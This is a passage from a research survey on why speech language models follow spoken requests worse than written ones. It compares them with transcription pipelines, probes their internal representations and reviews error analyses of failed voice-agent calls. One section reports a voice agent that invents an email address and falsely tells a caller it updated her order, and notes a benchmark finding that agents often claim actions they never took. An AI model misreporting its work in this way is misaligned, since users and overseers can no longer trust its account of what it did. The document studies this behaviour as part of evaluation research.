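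Hsu and colleagues then told Qwen to list the people and their claims before answering. Its accuracy on speech rose to 69.2%, and it solved one chain correctly after writing "Cass" for "Ka" and "Ignatia" for "Inga". With the same instructions, it scored 95.6% on text, so a 26-point gap remained.

Translation researchers call it a self-cascade when a speech model translates using its own transcript. In *Listening or Reading?* (2025), a model transcribes a recording and then translates using only that transcript. *OmniFusion* (2025) compares direct translation with translation through the model's own transcript.

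No published test of spoken instruction following appears to use this control. The control would be harder to run than the image version, because a model asked to transcribe a spoken request may answer it instead. The formula would count any resulting loss as mishearing, so the evaluator would have to check each transcript against the reference before giving it back to the model.

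## What does a pipeline built on the same language model show?

A pipeline can substitute for a speech model whose speech recognition is difficult to inspect. If both systems use the same text model and fail on the same requests, the pipeline's transcript suggests why. The comparison is much harder to interpret when the text models differ, as they did in most early tests.

### Pipelines and speech models in *VoiceBench*

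In Chen and colleagues' 2024 *VoiceBench* results, pipelines handled spoken requests much better than the openly available speech models. A pipeline with Whisper-large-v3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 79.1 out of 100 across all tasks, while DiVA, the best of these speech models, scored 55.7. GPT-4o-Audio scored 86.4, just behind a pipeline with Whisper and GPT-4o at 87.2. Some newer speech models now score higher than the GPT-4o pipeline on the benchmark, which appeared in a journal in 2026.

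The old results are still useful because they include scores for written requests. Each score in the table is the average of the share of prompts passed and the share of constraints met on the 345 IFEval prompts.

| | Text model | Written | Spoken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | 33.4% | 26.3% | 7.1 |
| DiVA | Llama-3-8B | 72.5% | 39.2% | 33.3 |
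| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.0% | 14.9% | 36.1 |

Qwen2-Audio scored 43 points below the pipeline on spoken requests, but it also scored 43 points below it on written ones. Its poor result therefore says little about audio. (Seven points is a larger share of its lower score, so speech may still have harmed it more than the pipeline.)

LLaMA-Omni is a better comparison, because this is its matched pipeline and both use Whisper's encoder. It trailed by 54.7 points on spoken requests, which splits into two parts:

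gap on spoken requests = gap on written requests + extra loss from speech

54.7 = 25.8 + 28.9

The 25.8-point loss can't come from mishearing, because those requests were written. Chen and colleagues attribute such losses to the additional training that turned the text model into a speech model. The other 28.9 points could be lost because the model misheard words or because it used the words it heard less effectively. Even a matched pipeline doesn't isolate the effect of the audio if training has changed the backbone, so the evaluator also needs the scores on written requests.

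Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found in *SpeechIQ* that pipelines beat speech models of similar size. They conclude that training on speech and text together makes the two interfere with each other. But all their pipelines answered questions with Qwen2-7B, while the speech models were built on various other text models, such as the older Vicuna in SALMONN. The pipelines could have won simply because Qwen2-7B was better at answering questions.

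### When should the two systems behave alike?

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, used matched pipelines and compared individual answers as well as average scores. The hypothesis concerns tasks that meet this condition:

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

A is the audio, T is the recogniser's transcript and Y is the right answer. The expression is the amount of information the audio adds about the right answer once the transcript is known. If the transcript is "Great job" and half of the people who say this are being sarcastic, the words leave one bit of uncertainty about whether the speaker is sincere, and tone of voice could remove most of it. If the question is whether a news item is about sport, the words are usually enough to answer it and the value is close to zero.

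According to the hypothesis, when the transcript of a question contains enough information to find the right answer, a speech model and its matched pipeline should give the same answer, even if it is wrong, because both depend on the same words. A sufficient transcript doesn't guarantee this, since a speech model could recover every word and still reason less well than it does from text.

The condition also depends on the recogniser. If it transcribes "List three fruits, in capital letters, without bananas" with "with" instead of "without", the recording still contains the "out" that the transcript lacks. The value is then no longer zero, even though the instruction seems to need only the words.

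Billa tested four speech models. Three had a pipeline meant to match their language model, with Whisper-large-v3 as the recogniser: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-multimodal. Gemini 2.0 Flash has no public backbone to match. The words should be enough for three of the tasks: sorting news items by topic (AG News), judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and answering multiple-choice questions about everyday life (CommonsenseQA). Two other tasks, recognising emotions (MELD) and sarcasm (MUStARD) in clips from television shows, also depend on the voice.

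### The same answers and the same mistakes

Two systems that are both usually right will often agree, and they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Billa found a κ of 0.93 between Ultravox and its matched pipeline. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With four equally common topics, chance agreement is 25%, so two systems that agree on 95% of news items have a κ of (0.95 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.93.

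Billa also counted how often the two systems chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. With four options, three are wrong, so random errors would match a third of the time.

| Ultravox and its matched pipeline | κ | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 options) | 0.93 | 96% | 33% |
| Everyday questions (5 options) | 0.78 | 85% | 25% |
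| Film reviews (2 options) | 0.75 | n/a | n/a |
| Emotions (7 options) | 0.52 | 68% | 17% |

The random baseline exaggerates the significance of the overlap because some wrong answers are more likely than others. For example, both systems labeled a story about iTunes selling a Band Aid song as business instead of the expected science and technology, and many text models might do the same. A pipeline with a different text model is a better baseline, and Billa found that the overlap with such pipelines was consistently lower.

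Using a mismatched text model in the pipeline also lowers agreement. On the everyday questions, Ultravox's κ was 0.78 with the matched pipeline and 0.65 with one that used Qwen2.5-7B. An evaluator who had only the Qwen2.5-7B version would have overstated how differently Ultravox works from a pipeline.

Billa describes Ultravox as nearly indistinguishable from its pipeline. That description fits the news items better than the film reviews. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, a κ of 0.75 means that the two systems disagreed on about 12.5% of them. Ultravox got 14.7% wrong. If the pipeline was about as accurate, it correctly judged about four in ten of the reviews that Ultravox got wrong, and the pipeline's transcripts can't explain those failures.

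Billa's third measure, McNemar's test, checks whether one system is reliably better than the other. It ignores every question that both got right or both got wrong, and uses only b, the number that the first system alone got right, and c, the number that the second alone got right:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For the everyday questions, the test found no significant difference between Ultravox and its pipeline (p = 0.29), but this doesn't show that they made the same mistakes. If each system correctly answered 100 questions that the other got wrong, χ² would be zero even though they shared no errors on those 200 questions.

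Of the news items that both systems got wrong, 81% had a correct transcript in the pipeline, so better recognition would not have helped it with these. Ultravox almost always chose the same wrong topic as the pipeline, so the most likely cause is the text model they share. A matched pipeline is most useful for this kind of comparison, because it can suggest why a speech model failed when that model has no transcript of its own.

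On the film reviews, 66% of the shared errors came with a degraded transcript. Billa points out that one dropped negation can reverse a review's sentiment. But to attribute the errors to the transcripts, an evaluator would have to know how often the transcripts were degraded when both systems were right. If that figure were also 66%, degraded transcripts would not explain the errors. Some of the dataset's labels are also debatable. Both systems called "chilling tale of great crimes" negative, but the dataset labels it positive.

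### Tasks that barely test hearing

Billa also compared two pipelines that shared a text model but had different recognisers, Whisper-large-v3 and the much weaker Whisper-small. Their answers agreed almost completely, with κ between 0.93 and 0.98. On the everyday questions, the weaker recogniser lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 78.7%.

Billa takes this as confirmation that even a flawed transcript is enough for these tasks. That seems right, but it also means the tasks reveal little about mishearing. The chance of passing after a mishearing, g in the earlier formula for the score, must be high. A news item about football contains many words that indicate its topic, whereas a request to leave out bananas may depend on a single "without".

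None of Billa's tasks has checkable constraints. On the spoken IFEval prompts from *VoiceBench*, an earlier version of Ultravox scored 66.5%, three points below the pipeline with the same Llama model. These averages don't show whether the two systems failed on the same prompts.

The speech for the three word-based tasks came from six synthetic voices, which may also make the systems look more alike than they would in use. Chen and colleagues tested systems on everyday questions in both real and synthetic recordings, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The pipeline scored 4.04 on the real recordings and 4.22 on the synthetic ones, while the speech model VITA scored 2.15 and 3.21. The gap between them was almost twice as large with real speech.

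### Was the pipeline for Qwen2-Audio really matched?

Qwen2-Audio agreed much less with its supposedly matched pipeline, with κ between 0.54 and 0.85 on the word-based tasks. Billa concludes that the model processes speech differently.

However, the pipeline used the wrong text model. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and *Speech-IFEval* both identify Qwen2-Audio's backbone as Qwen-7B, not its successor Qwen2-7B. Billa's own measurements support this, because they include hidden vectors from layer 31 of Qwen2-Audio. Qwen2-7B has only 28 layers, according to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Qwen-7B has 32, as *Qwen-Audio* (2023) confirms, so layer 31 is its last if the count starts at zero.

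The low agreement may therefore come from the audio processing, the different text model or both. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2-7B in the pipeline barely helped, which makes sense because neither is the backbone. On film reviews, κ fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

Using Qwen-7B would not fully solve the problem. Chu and colleagues trained the text model's weights along with the audio encoder, then trained the whole system further to follow instructions and match human preferences. Qwen-7B had none of this training, so the comparison would mix its effects with those of audio. For a model like this, an evaluator can give Whisper's transcripts to the speech model itself as written text, as Hsu and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Omni, so that the weights are identical in both conditions.

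Ultravox is unusually easy for a pipeline to match. Its developers kept the backbone frozen and trained only the connector and a Whisper encoder, according to *Model Card for Ultravox*. They trained the model to give each possible next token the same score when it hears speech as the backbone would when given the matching text. Ultravox's high agreement with a Whisper and Llama pipeline shows that this largely worked, but it is weak evidence about speech models trained in other ways.

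### Looking for the transcript inside the model

Billa next looked for signs of a transcript inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. A text model processes its input in a series of layers and converts a vector into a word only after the last one. A technique called the logit lens applies that conversion to the vectors of earlier layers to see which words they are closest to.

Almost nothing readable appeared in the first half of Ultravox's layers. By layer 31, 34% of the tokens Billa read out also occurred in the reference transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the readout included "the House of Commons in July". For Qwen2-Audio, the share of matching tokens peaked at 23%.

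To test whether this text was good enough to explain the model's answers, Billa gave it to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B as if it were a transcript.

| | Ultravox | Llama with the text read out of Ultravox |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Film reviews | 84.2% | 51.3% |
| Everyday questions | 66.9% | 33.1% |

A few keywords were enough to identify the news topics. On film reviews, the copy of Llama did no better than guessing, although Ultravox itself got 84% right, so Ultravox must have had information that the readout lacked. If "without" is absent from the readout, an evaluator therefore can't conclude that the model missed the word.

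Finally, Billa tried to remove the text from the vectors. A vector is a point in a space with thousands of directions, some of which help predict the words in the recording. Billa identified 159 directions that predict the first word of a recording and erased them at nine layers while the model ran. As a control, Billa erased 159 random directions instead.

| | Normal | Text directions erased | Random directions erased | Guessing |
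|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, news topics | 82.9% | 0.0% | 78.9% | 25% |
| Ultravox, film reviews | 86.1% | 0.0% | 84.6% | 50% |
| Ultravox, everyday questions | 70.4% | 0.1% | 58.6% | 20% |
| Qwen2-Audio, news topics | 80.6% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 25% |
| Qwen2-Audio, film reviews | 83.0% | 0.0% | 79.5% | 50% |
| Qwen2-Audio, everyday questions | 63.6% | 0.0% | 51.0% | 20% |

Billa concludes that the models need an internal text representation to answer. Erasing 159 random directions as a control didn't cause the collapse, although it lowered scores on the everyday questions by 12 to 13 points.

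But losing the transcript alone would not explain scores this low. As with SALMONN's gender answers, a score of zero is far below chance and suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers. Billa applied the erasure both while the models processed the recordings and while they wrote their replies, so it may have damaged their ability to produce words.

A milder erasure supports this suspicion. When Billa removed directions that predict the sequence of characters, Ultravox still got 63.8% of film reviews right but only 9.0% of news topics. If the erasure had mainly made the words harder to recognize, accuracy on news topics should have fallen less, since a few keywords are enough to identify them. Testing the models on written questions with the erasure applied would help settle the matter, because failing those too would mean the erasure had disrupted more than speech recognition.

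### Noise and short commands

Billa's pipelines degraded less than the speech models when there were other voices in the background. With speech and noise equally loud (0 dB), the pipeline with Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the task. Gemini's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, so it went from 2.0 points ahead of that pipeline to 5.6 behind. The two systems use different text models, so the size of the lead means little, but each system's own drop shows how much the noise affected it.

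Scores can also drop under noise for reasons other than mishearing. Ultravox's developers trained the version that Billa tested to output a special marker when a recording is too noisy or has no clear speech. If the model did so here, the marker would have counted as a wrong answer, although reporting unclear audio would be sensible behavior in an assistant.

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* found the opposite ranking for spoken commands, where a system must produce the right action and its details in a structured format. It compared Qwen2.5-Omni with pipelines that joined Whisper-large-v3 to Qwen2.5 text models of the same size. The researchers trained both kinds of system on the same written examples, without any recordings of the commands. They also tested each system on the reference transcripts to measure how well it did the task from text alone.

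The table shows the larger models, which have about seven billion parameters in their text component.

| | Reference transcript | Clean speech | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple smart-home commands, fully correct** | | | | |
| Speech model | 100% | 99.3% | 87.8% | 65.8% |
| Pipeline | 100% | 98.3% | 82.9% | 60.2% |
| **Smart-home function calls, fully correct** | | | | |
| Speech model | 94.4% | 90.2% | 76.8% | 55.3% |
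| Pipeline | 93.9% | 89.7% | 73.6% | 44.8% |
| **Varied home-assistant requests, right intent** | | | | |
| Speech model | 91.6% | 86.0% | 59.5% | 33.3% |
| Pipeline | 91.2% | 82.0% | 50.7% | 26.1% |
| **The same requests, details (F1)** | | | | |
| Speech model | 83.2 | 65.1 | 42.3 | 22.4 |
| Pipeline | 83.9 | 59.8 | 39.6 | 20.7 |

Given reference transcripts, the two systems scored within a point of each other on every measure, so differences in their text models can't explain much of the gap under noise. Both systems got all 3,793 simple commands right from text, so every failure on the spoken versions began with the audio.

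The pipeline lost 38 points on those commands at 0 dB, compared with at most 4.2 points for Billa's pipeline, although both used Whisper-large-v3 and noise from the same collection of recordings. Differences in the voices and in how the researchers mixed the noise may explain some of the gap, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. "Heat down" has two words, and losing either one changes the command. Losing a single word often changes an instruction with constraints too, so Billa's small losses under noise don't reliably predict how well a pipeline would follow such instructions.

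The speech model's advantage was less consistent for details than for the general purpose of a request. Among the smaller models, the pipeline was very slightly ahead on details at 5 dB and below. In the earlier example where the speech model replaced "rap" with "rock", the pipeline had the correct transcript and got the genre right. The study covers only one model family, with one training run for each system.

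Some developers treat the pipeline's performance as the upper limit for a speech model. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) does so for a model trained only on speech recognition. On speech translation, which it had not been trained on, the model came close to the pipeline's score and almost always did the requested task. The spoken commands show that a speech model can beat the pipeline when the transcript loses information, so the pipeline isn't a true upper limit. In a comparison of tool calling that included Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and GPT-Realtime-1.5, *From Text to Voice* (2026) likewise found that neither design was always better.

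Three examples from the command study, all at 5 dB, show what a transcript can lose:

| What the speaker said | Whisper's transcript | Pipeline | Speech model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heat down" | "Feet down." | Deactivate the feet | Decrease the heat |
| "is it going to rain on monday" | "Is it going straight on Monday?" | Transport query | Weather query |
| "Turn off the screen brightness." | "turn off this room privately." | Turn off privacy mode | Set brightness to zero |

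In each case, the pipeline's text model made some sense of the words it received. Whisper outputs only one transcript, so once it had written "Feet", the text model had no sign that the speaker might have said "Heat". A speech model's vectors may keep evidence for both words until the backbone, which has learned what the commands are about, selects the more likely one. The speech model may also just have a better encoder for these recordings.

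Giving the pipeline several candidate transcripts would help to separate these explanations. Wan and colleagues tested a pipeline like this, in which GPT-4o inferred the most accurate transcript from five Whisper candidates. If "Heat down" were among the candidates and the pipeline then chose the right command, the first error would have come from committing to one transcript too early. If none of the candidates contained "heat", the speech model would more likely have succeeded because it recognized the audio more accurately.

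## What do analysts find when they examine failures one by one?

Comparing scores shows how much worse a model does on spoken requests, but not why it failed on a particular one. Some researchers therefore label what went wrong in each failure. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) did this for 91 failed calls to customer-service agents.

### Text and voice agents on the same tasks

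The calls come from a test with 278 tasks: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. The tasks come from τ²-bench, the text test that *SpeechGym* also adapted, and an agent again passes only if it meets every requirement. GPT-4.1 plays the caller, and a synthetic voice reads its lines. The caller and the agent can talk at the same time, as on a real phone call.

| Share of tasks completed | Text | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
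|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | | |
| xAI's Grok voice agent | | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-realtime-1.5 | | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live | | 31% | 26% |

In the clean condition, callers have American accents and the only distortion is telephone compression. The realistic condition adds noise, other accents and interruptions. In April 2026, Sierra, the company behind the test, reported a best score of 67%, up 29 points from the previous record. That puts the previous record at 38%, so the new score is probably for realistic audio too.

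The 34-point difference between GPT-5 and the best voice agent doesn't isolate the effect of audio, because GPT-5 isn't the text version of any of the voice agents. The comparison depends heavily on which text model is the reference. On the telecoms tasks, xAI's voice agent completed 58% with clean audio, while GPT-5 completed 90% and GPT-4.1 only 34%, so the voice agent would come out ahead if GPT-4.1 were the reference.

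Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately, using the retail tasks.

| Retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With other accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With turn-taking problems | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

"Noise" includes car horns, muffled speech and short gaps in the signal. "Turn-taking problems" include interruptions, coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to someone else in the room. Turn-taking problems reduced performance more on average than noise did, and they can make an agent fail even when it recognizes every word.

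Small differences in the table mean little, because scores vary between runs. OpenAI's agent completed 71% of the clean tasks in this run but averaged 67.5% over two runs, which implies about 64% in the other. xAI's agent lost 18 points with accented callers, a drop that is much harder to attribute to chance. Google's agent lost only one point with the same callers, so the accents did not make the speech unintelligible. However, the accents came from synthetic voices, and real speakers might give different results.

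### What went wrong in 91 calls

For the error analysis, Ray and colleagues chose two groups of tasks. In the "voice-fragile" group, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both completed the tasks in text, but most of the voice agents failed with clean audio. In the "noise-fragile" group, most voice agents succeeded with clean audio and most failed with realistic audio. Two raters examined every failed call on these tasks and decided whether the agent or the simulated caller made the first critical error, and what kind of error it was. They agreed on 76 of the 91 calls (84%) and settled the rest by discussion.

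| First critical error | Voice-fragile, clean audio | Noise-fragile, realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: logical | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: missed speech or went silent | 1 | 4 |
| Agent: ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Caller: logical | 9 | 1 |
| Caller: hung up too early | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **43** | **48** |

Ray and colleagues report that the agent, rather than the simulated caller, caused 79% of the failures in the voice-fragile group and 90% in the noise-fragile group. The agent's errors include mishearing, such as getting an email address wrong, so these percentages don't show how often the agent heard the caller correctly and then did the wrong thing.

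Transcription errors account for 23% of the failures with clean audio and 33% with realistic audio. With so few calls, that increase could be due to chance, and so could the difference between 13 logical errors and 10 transcription errors. Counting the calls where the agent missed speech or went silent as mishearings too raises the shares to 26% and 42%, but some of those agents may have heard the caller and stopped responding.

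The number of instruction-following failures is even less certain. The "logical" category includes failures to follow instructions, such as not asking the caller to confirm a change, but also faulty reasoning, badly formatted tool calls and losing track of the conversation. Among the 43 clean-audio failures, anywhere from none to 13 of the logical errors could be instruction-following failures.

The name "voice-fragile" can also mislead. Ray and colleagues say that this group isolates the challenges of voice interaction, but they selected tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 completed in text, not tasks that the voice agents' own backbones completed. A failure therefore counts as caused by voice even if the agent's backbone would have failed the same task in text. The selection also leaves out tasks that either text model failed. Those tasks probably demand the most reasoning, so logical errors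 may be more common among all failed calls than among these 43.

The noise-fragile group has a better control because the voice agents themselves completed most of its tasks with clean audio. But a task qualified if two of the three agents succeeded, so some of the 48 failures may come from an agent that had already failed with clean audio.

The order of events in a call also affects the labels. An agent has to verify the caller's identity before it can do anything else, and Ray and colleagues call this step the main bottleneck. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in telecoms and retail calls, where some systems never recovered from a misheard name, even after the caller spelled it. If a call fails at this point, nobody finds out whether the agent would have followed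 later instructions.

The tasks can't be cleanly divided into hearing problems and reasoning problems. All three agents failed four of the noise-fragile tasks, each with a different kind of error, and only one of the three errors was in transcription.

### Why other studies give different shares

Three other studies sorted wrong answers to questions about recordings. *MMAR* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 wrong answers by Audio-Reasoner, a model built on Qwen2-Audio, to multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. *PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed four speech models that had to reason step by step about spoken passages. *SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify roughly 1,040 wrong answers by three models to questions about Indonesian, Thai and Malay recordings.

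| Failures examined | Attributed to hearing | Largest other category |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, clean audio | 23% | Logical, 30% |
| Ray and colleagues, realistic audio | 33% | Logical, 33% |
| Ma and colleagues | 37% | "Other", 34% |
| Yang and colleagues | Under 15% | Reasoning, over 85% |
| Rajgarhia and colleagues | 25% | Comprehension, 57% |

Part of the spread comes from the definitions. Ma and colleagues' 37% covers all "perceptual" errors, including failures to identify a sound or follow the structure of a piece of music, so misheard words account for at most 37% of failures. Reasoning errors make up 20% and gaps in knowledge 9%. The remaining 34% fall under "other", which combines misread instructions with garbled output and final answers that contradict the model's own reasoning. Instruction-following failures could therefore make up any share up to 34%.

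Rajgarhia and colleagues define "perception" errors more narrowly, as mishearing words or numbers. In a "comprehension" error, the model hears the words roughly right but misunderstands them. But about three quarters of their questions are about accent, intonation or emotion. A model that can't hear the difference between two Thai dialects hasn't necessarily misheard a word, so the auditor could easily label its error "comprehension". The 57% therefore probably includes many failures that began with how the model heard the audio.

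The kinds of errors also depend on the recordings. On questions about what people said in regional Thai dialects, 62% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's errors were perception errors, though it gave only about 45 wrong answers. When Rajgarhia and colleagues replaced these recordings with correct transcripts, Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59% to 82%, which removed 56% of its errors. Although the results come from different versions of Gemini, both point to problems with perception. For MERaLiON, a smaller model for Southeast Asian languages, the auditor classified 55% of errors on these questions as perception errors, but the transcript test does not support that label. The model's accuracy fell from 35.5% with audio to 10.8% with transcripts, evidently because it had other trouble with the written version.

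Noise can change the breakdown of failures by cause even if the model and the questions stay the same. Yang and colleagues tested Fun-Audio-Chat on passages in ten major languages, and heavy noise raised its share of wrong answers from 15% to 34%. Noise therefore accounts for more than half of the wrong answers in the noisy condition, and an analyst who sorted them would presumably attribute far more to hearing than one who sorted the failures on clean recordings.

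The language of the questions has a similar effect. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 85% of the questions correctly in the major languages but only 40% in 81 less common ones, although the questions were translations of the same originals. Most of its failures in the less common languages must therefore involve trouble with the language itself, either in the audio or in the backbone. The finding that over 85% of errors arose after the speech was heard correctly is unlikely to apply to those languages.

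Weak models also fail differently from strong ones. Audio-Reasoner answered 36.8% of Ma and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with the 29.3% expected from guessing. Its errors are a poor guide to those of a model that hears well and fails mainly on the hardest questions.

Finally, the result depends on which error the analyst labels. For *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,872 written chains of reasoning from six models and marked each of the 23,497 steps as right or wrong. The first error usually came in the second or third step. Early errors were mostly about which sounds were present and what they were like, while later ones more often involved faulty inference or evidence applied to the wrong thing. So an analyst who labels the first error will find more hearing problems than one who labels the step just before the wrong answer.

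Zhao and colleagues mark a later step as wrong if it adopts an earlier mistake as fact. If a model mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" and then correctly adds ten to get sixty, they would count the sum as a second error. Under a rule that counted only new mistakes, the mishearing would be the only error.

### What a model's stated reasoning can show

A wrong answer alone rarely reveals its cause. In one of Ma and colleagues' questions, a recording captures an object falling into a well, and the model has to work out the depth. The splash is audible 8 seconds after the drop. If the fall takes T seconds, the sound has 8 − T seconds to travel back up:

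depth = ½ × g × T² = v × (8 − T)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and v is the speed of sound. The depth is about 260 m, so the correct option is 200–300 m. Ma and colleagues describe three possible errors. A model that hears 6 seconds instead of 8 gets about 150 m. A model that leaves out the time the sound takes to return gets about 314 m. A model that solves the equation incorrectly and finds T = 6.5 gets about 207 m. They list 207 m as a wrong answer, but it falls within the correct option, so the model would pass and its mistake would not appear in an analysis of failures.

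Analysts often rely on the reasoning that models write before they answer, because it can show the cause of a failure, as when a model writes down "6 seconds". Because the models quoted the relevant parts of the passage accurately, Yang and colleagues concluded that most errors arose after the models had heard it correctly. In their clearest example, Step-Audio-2 explained why option D was right and then answered A, which mishearing the passage cannot explain.

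Another of their examples is less convincing. The spoken question asked which option content theories are *not* centered on. Qwen2.5-Omni wrote that A was not central and D was, then chose D. Yang and colleagues classify this as a reasoning error in which the model ignored the negation. But a model that hadn't heard the word "not" would write the same reasoning and choose the same option. The text shows that the model understood the passage, but not whether it heard the whole question. Yang and colleagues also don't state how many failures they examined or who judged them, so the 85% figure is hard to assess.

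A model can write plausible reasoning about a recording it hasn't received. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) replaced recordings with silence and had a judge compare the new reasoning with the original on a scale from 1 (opposite conclusions) to 5 (same meaning). On one set of questions, Audio Flamingo 3 averaged 3.65 with silence, compared with 4.41 when only a fifth of each recording was missing. Its reasoning evidently relied a good deal on the written questions. Qwen2.5-Omni more often responded that it couldn't hear anything.

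The reasoning did influence the answers. Both models changed their answers more often when Mousavi and colleagues cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with filler text. A stated chain of reasoning can therefore show how a model reached its answer while giving a false impression of what it recognized in the audio.

### Failures with more than one cause

Ray and colleagues print one failed call in full, which isn't among the 91. A caller on a busy street wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle for an easier one and to correct the address on her profile and orders. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash Live, first tries to find her account with an email address it made up. It then gets her name and postcode right, finds the account and correctly changes the house number on her profile from 443 to 445. It also tells her, falsely, that it has updated the address on one of her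 orders. In all, it makes only one of the four required changes.

The false claim about the order is not a hearing error, because the agent had just offered to make that change and the caller had accepted. Among 1,290 failed checks, *VAmoS Bench (2026)* found at least 27 cases of agents claiming to have done something they had not. These cases came from 10 of the 11 agents it tested.

The missing exchange is harder to explain. The agent asked whether the caller would like a 500-piece puzzle, and she answered "Yes, please" in a muffled voice. After about five seconds of silence from the agent, she moved on to her address, and neither of them returned to the puzzle. The agent may not have recognized her answer, or it may have recognized it and failed to act. Even if it missed those two words, it still failed to complete a request that she had made clearly at the start of the call.

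A single label for the first critical error leaves out all of this. In this call, that error might be the invented email address, although the agent recovered from it within a minute. A similar problem arises when an agent gets a name wrong after ignoring its instruction to ask for the spelling, because better hearing would have prevented the failure and following the instruction might have prevented it too.

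*ACCORD* (2026) offers a partial solution for text agents. It allows several labels for one failure, separates misreading the instruction from faulty reasoning, and has a label for agents that retrieved the right information and then overlooked it. A voice version could similarly distinguish details the agent never heard from those it heard and later ignored.

### Can a judge find the faulty step?

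Labeling failures by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models for it. Rajgarhia and colleagues relied on a single model, which compared the written reasoning with the reference transcript. They checked only a small random subset of its labels and acknowledge that they did no systematic human review.

Current models have difficulty finding the first error in a chain of reasoning about audio. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models on this task. The best, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 63.5, while random answers scored 2.6. The two strongest open models, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, did worse on their own reasoning than on other models' reasoning. Asking a speech model to explain its own failure is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check.

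A high score on such a test may not mean much either. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined three tests in which a judge has to identify the step or agent that made a task fail. In one set of 311 runs, the test's developers had planted an error in each, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at that step. Judges trained on these runs found the error at least 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, found 58.8% of the errors in the original runs but lost only 4.2 points when the reasoning was added.

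Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. In another test, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that used only the words of the current step.

| Errors located correctly | Simple classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 71 of 108 | 52 of 108 |
| Natural | 11 of 55 | 30 of 55 |
| All | 82 of 163 | 82 of 163 |

The two methods have the same overall score only because of the test's particular mix of errors. The classifier can't compare one step with another, so it must be reacting to the wording of the planted errors. The natural errors also came mostly from different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

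The same problem could arise with speech, though Xu and Gao did not study voice agents. An evaluator might test a judge by changing "fifteen" to "fifty" in some transcripts and checking whether it identifies that word as the cause of the failure. A judge that passes this test might still miss natural mishearings, which may be less obvious or occur together with other mistakes. To check, the evaluator would need real failed calls whose causes are known from other evidence, such as a rerun with the correct transcript.

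## What besides mishearing makes spoken requests harder to follow?

A model can recognize every word of a spoken request and still do worse than it would on a written one. People word requests differently when they speak, and they correct themselves as they go. Many voice systems also have to answer within a second or two, which leaves little time to reason. Even with the same words and enough time, a speech model may use spoken input less effectively than written input.

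### Casual wording

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) studied wording alone by giving text models written versions of what people might say aloud, so there was no audio to mishear. A language model reworded questions from six existing tests in two styles, one casual and the other like a prepared talk. In the casual style, "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week" became "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper..."

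The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Change to the written question | School maths | Short programs | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual speech | −5.7 | −6.2 | −1.6 |
| Casual speech with the fillers removed | −6.2 | −6.7 | −1.3 |
| Original wording with fillers added | −3.4 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| Original wording without capitals or punctuation | −2.2 | −4.5 | −0.1 |
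| Prepared talk | −2.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 |

The largest loss from casual wording was 20.3 points, for Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, the programming test. The other four models lost an average of about 3 points on that test.

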